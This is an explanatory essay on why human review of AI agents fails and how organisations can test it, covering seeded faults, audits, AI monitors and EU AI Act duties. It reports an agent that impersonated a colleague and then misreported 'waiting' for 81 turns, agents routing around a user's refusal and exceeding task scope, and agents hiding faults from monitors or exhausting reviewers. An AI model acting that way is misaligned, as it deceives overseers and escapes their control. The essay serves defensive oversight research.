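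According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued in a response to a US government consultation that people should see only actions with a higher impact or an uncertain outcome. Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking about every action. These companies sell agents and benefit from fewer interruptions, but the arithmetic supports their argument. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same case with a model in which each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a system can become less safe by asking more often. The paper assumes this fatigue and does not measure it in people.

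*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes three levels of oversight. Agents carry out low-risk actions on their own, a person confirms medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence, and high-risk actions need independent verification.

Any such rule will miss some faults, especially when an agent is confidently wrong about something that looks routine. The reviewer in the example could therefore spend the day on 24 actions chosen for their risk, four drawn at random from the rest, and two with seeded faults. If the 24 risky actions contained five of the day's 20 faults, the reviewer would catch four or five faults, compared with fewer than one by looking at everything.

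The other 15 faults would almost never reach the reviewer, so the organisation has to make them less harmful in some other way, for example by letting agents take unreviewed actions only if someone can undo them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly recommends setting limits in advance, instead of sending the action to a reviewer, when a competent reviewer would need longer than the decision allows.

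Reviewing the four random actions a day can reveal only a very bad selection rule. After 30 working days, the reviewer would have seen 120 of them. If all 120 were sound, the organisation could be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of the actions the rule did not choose were faulty, but there could still be as many as 49 faults a day.

### Time, evidence and the power to refuse

An average of twelve minutes per action exists only on paper unless something happens when the time runs out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when the load exceeds an institution's capacity, reviewers keep approving at the usual rate, either in batches or by relying on signs such as an applicant's reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. Neither work measures how often it happens, but Cigna's batches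 of denials fit the description.

A simple safeguard is to treat every action still in the queue at the end of the day as not approved. The agents then have to wait, which makes the shortage of reviewers visible to whoever wants the work done. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring such delays in three parts: from an agent's action to an AI monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix.

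The reviewer also needs evidence that could expose the mistake, and an agent's closing summary often lacks it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

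In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some files. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the latest status report would have concluded that a colleague was slow to answer. Checking the agent's chat account would have revealed the problem immediately.

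These results suggest that reviewers should see the agent's early decisions and anything in the record that contradicts its later claims. But Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain many contradictions, and flagging each one would then produce mostly false alarms. The researchers also used an AI system for the annotation, although they compared its results with human labels where they could.

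Reviewers need the authority to refuse, and refusing should take no more effort than approving. A refusal should also cover the outcome, not only the specific command. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another way to reach their goal after a user denies a request, and that they can exceed the scope of a task without breaking any permission. A reviewer who refuses one command to delete customer records may soon face a different command with the same effect.

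Reviewers may also have their own reasons to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. Programmers who review their own agents' code routinely break this rule, since approving the code finishes their task. A separate reviewer would have less reason to approve it carelessly, but would know less about the task and take longer to find a fault, so separate review makes most sense for high-risk actions. The paper also suggests dividing long or high-stakes oversight into shifts and rotating people between tasks.

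### Audits and consequences

Auditing a sample of approvals gives reviewers a reason to expect questions about how they checked. The auditor should examine the work before learning what the first reviewer concluded, so that the conclusion doesn't influence the audit, as it did when nurses checked each other's doses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording, for randomly selected pieces of AI-generated work, what kind of human review took place, how much AI systems helped, how serious any defects were, and whether they were found during the review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use.

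Audits find escaped faults slowly. In the example, the reviewer approves about 19 of the 24 risky actions each day, and about 2% of those approvals contain a fault. A colleague who spent 12 minutes a day re-examining one approved action would find an escaped fault about once every nine weeks.

Even a reviewer who spends the full 12 minutes on every action misses 9% of faults, which here comes to about one every two days. A manager who punished every escaped fault would therefore regularly punish this careful reviewer. Managers should instead base consequences on missed checks, such as approving an action without opening the evidence. Logs can record whether the reviewer opened the evidence, but not whether they read it.

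Seeded faults help distinguish carelessness from bad luck. After ten days, a reviewer who used the full 12 minutes would have missed about two of 20 seeded faults, while one who approved everything unread would have missed all 20. A reviewer who opens the right evidence and still misses many seeded faults needs training or different work, and a penalty would help little.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests a quicker indicator. A person who never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". The indicator works well only if faults are common. The reviewer in the example should refuse about four or five risky actions a day, so a day without a refusal would be suspicious. If only 1% of actions were faulty, a careful reviewer who saw 24 a day would refuse nothing on four days out of five.

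### What 59 seeded faults can prove

If a reviewer misses a share m of faults, the chance of catching all of k seeded faults is

(1 − m)^k

A reviewer who misses 5% of seeded faults has a 4.8% chance of catching 59 in a row, so catching all 59 shows with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 5% of faults like these. Lijo uses the same calculation for audits that find nothing wrong. At two seeded faults a day, the test takes 30 working days. Allowing one miss raises the number of seeded faults needed to 93, and an organisation should decide whether to allow it before the test starts.

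The test is demanding, as the table shows for different ways of spending the same 360 minutes.

| Actions reviewed per day | Time for each | Faults missed in those actions | Chance of catching all 59 seeded faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.8 seconds | 96% | Practically zero |
| 30 | 12 minutes | 9% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 15 minutes | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 24 minutes | 0.8% | 61% |

The reviewer with 12 minutes per action would almost certainly fail. The organisation would have to halve the number of actions, make faults quicker to find, or make a weaker claim. For example, it could show that reviewers miss fewer than 20% of faults by seeding only 14 faults, if reviewers caught them all.

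A perfect score on seeded faults can overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones if the seeded faults are easier. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, people fixed some defects far more often than others, so the result of a test built from one kind of defect would have depended heavily on which kind it was. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of obvious faults and 40% of subtle ones. If all the seeded faults are obvious but half of the real ones are subtle, the measured catch rate will be 98% when the true rate is 69%.

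Organisations can make tests with seeded faults more realistic by copying faults that past reviews missed, and they can report the results for each kind of fault separately. This still leaves a gap, because they can copy only the missed faults that somebody eventually found. Seeded faults must also look like ordinary work. If someone seeds a fault by changing a figure in a table but leaves the old one in the text, reviewers may learn to look for that mismatch.

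Seeding can also change what it measures. Frequent seeded faults can make reviewers look harder, as extra targets did in visual search, so a good score may not last once the seeding stops. The software has to withdraw every seeded fault that a reviewer approves, or the test will cause harm.

### When to make an alert more visible

Attention interventions are still useful when reviewers would otherwise miss an alert. Suppose a reviewer is halfway through a 12-minute check when a monitor reports that an agent is deleting a database. If the report appears as a small icon that reviewers notice only 40% of the time, a bonus or deadline would not help those who never saw it. An alert that they notice 90% of the time would more than double the number of deletions they can stop.

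Better alerts also take little time to design. A redesign might take one person two days, or 16 hours, and add nothing to the time each check takes. If each missed fault wastes ten hours, preventing two saves more time than the redesign took. Better alerts can therefore be worth having even if their effect is small, provided the organisation still gives reviewers the time and evidence they need to check.

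An organisation can find out whether more visible alerts would help by sending test alerts and logging how many people open them. If people already open nearly all of them, greater visibility will achieve little. The organisation also has to keep prominent alerts rare, since they compete for attention. Attackers may exploit that competition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or to reassure them with harmless-looking summaries.

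### When the work outgrows the reviewer

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly. Agents can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. A fault in work of that size may take much longer to find than a fault in a single command. If the average search takes 50 minutes instead of five, a 12-minute check finds 21% of faults. Finding 91% would take two hours, so the reviewer in the example could examine three pieces of work a day.

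The number of agents can also grow much faster than the number of reviewers. If agents took 20,000 actions a day instead of 2,000, one person's 30 daily checks would cover 0.15% of the actions instead of 1.5%. Keeping coverage at 1.5% would take ten reviewers, and the organisation would lose some of the savings it adopted the agents to achieve.

AI developers sometimes rely on human oversight without showing that it works. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, DeepMind assumed that people would oversee AI systems inside the company at least as effectively as they oversee employees. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that DeepMind had asserted this without demonstrating it.

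More reviewers and more time would solve only part of the problem, because some faults lie beyond the reviewer's ability. The search model can include them with one more term. If a is the share of faults that the reviewer would recognise on seeing them, the chance of finding a fault within V minutes becomes

a × (1 − e^(−V/κ))

If a is 60% and κ is five minutes, the reviewer finds 55% of faults in 12 minutes and can never find more than 60%. Bonuses and accountability may persuade people to look for longer, which raises V, but they do not change a. The Nairobi students with a month's income at stake ran into the same limit.

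Seeded faults can hide this limit, because people mostly plant faults they understand. A reviewer could catch all 59 and still be unable to recognise a kind of fault that nobody in the organisation knows about.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers be able to do the task without the machine and keep practising it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* likewise recommends regular exercises without AI. Such practice protects skills that people already have, but requiring reviewers to be able to do every task themselves is too strict, because people can check some answers they would have struggled to find, such as a route through a maze. The requirement is also too hard to meet when a system outperforms every human expert, since no amount of practice will let reviewers match it.

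An organisation in that position can bring in a specialist, have the agent break the work into parts that people can test separately, or require answers in a form that ordinary software can verify. If none of these is possible, a person's approval adds little protection, and it is safer to keep the agent away from actions that could do serious harm.

### Relying on AI to review AI

Software can take over much of the checking, and it does not always have to be AI. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared three ways of testing research claims against recorded evidence that contained 553 planted faults. A checker that applied fixed rules caught all 553. An AI judge with the same evidence caught 342 (62%). Another AI judge that also had a calculator caught 319, partly because it completed fewer of the tests, and it rarely used the calculator's results.

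Ordinary software is therefore likely to be better than people at catching faults that someone can write a rule for, and people can spend their time on other faults. The perfect score applies only to faults that the rules cover.

AI monitors can examine work that no written rules cover, and they can point a reviewer to the suspicious part. But the reviewer then has to trust the monitor as well as the agent. If a monitor flags 62% of faults, like the better AI judge, and a reviewer who sees only the flagged work catches 91% of those, together they catch 56%. Most of the missed faults never reach the reviewer, so the reviewer's record still looks excellent.

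*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes testing monitors and people together by planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both. It reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested the monitors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools by inserting failures of varying severity into records of real agent activity. Those tests covered only the monitors. An organisation also needs to know what its people do when a monitor raises no alert, because Lyell and colleagues' medical students missed more faults with faulty alerts than with no alerts. The four random actions in the worked example give the reviewer some practice at checking without a prompt.

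Monitors are much easier to test than people. One reviewer needs six weeks to review 59 seeded faults, but a monitor can process thousands in a day. Catching 2,995 in a row would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1%. As with people, the result applies only to faults like the seeded ones. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same faults the agent does, and an agent that deliberately hid a fault could make it harder to find than any in the test.

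### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop it. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

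Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

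The AI Act's clause on automation bias calls for a measure aimed at reviewers' attention. A provider might meet it with a training page or an on-screen notice, the kind of measure that Parasuraman and Manzey found ineffective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the provider of a hiring system does not decide how many applicants an employer gives each recruiter to review in an hour.

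Other parts of the law come closer to meeting the conditions for a real check. Its references to authority and support could cover the power to refuse and enough time to use it, though the two articles set no minimum time and do not require anyone to measure how many faults overseers catch. For biometric identification, at least two competent people must "separately" verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification could rule out the primed checks that made nurses' double-checking so weak. But the EU or its member states can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

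Faas and colleagues cite a list of four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can undermine), and the motivation to do the job well. The two articles discuss the first two at some length. They leave motivation to the employer, although much of the evidence on checking is about motivation.

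### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

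An agency can escape the first kind of rule by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion often fails too, according to the evidence Green collected. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. When American judges departed from an algorithm's advice, they frequently did so by detaining defendants it had recommended for release. None of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight precisely enough for anyone to tell whether an agency had achieved it.

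Green also objects that these rules legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and it can blame that person when something goes wrong. The reviewer then becomes what Elish called a moral crumple zone, and the agency has less reason to fix or abandon the algorithm.

Green's evidence is strongest for predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can verify such a prediction when making the decision, whereas a programmer can test code and a lawyer can look up a case. His conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms therefore applies less clearly to work that they can check against a source. There are exceptions even among predictions, and Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

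Green does not propose removing people from these decisions. He wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

Seeded faults could supply some of that evidence. An agency could put the wrong age or criminal record into a sample of test cases and count how many its reviewers notice. It couldn't plant a wrong prediction in the same way, because nobody knows in advance which defendants will reoffend. Agencies would therefore find it hardest to justify human oversight for the predictions that worry Green most. Under his proposal, an agency that can't show its oversight works would not be allowed to use the algorithm.
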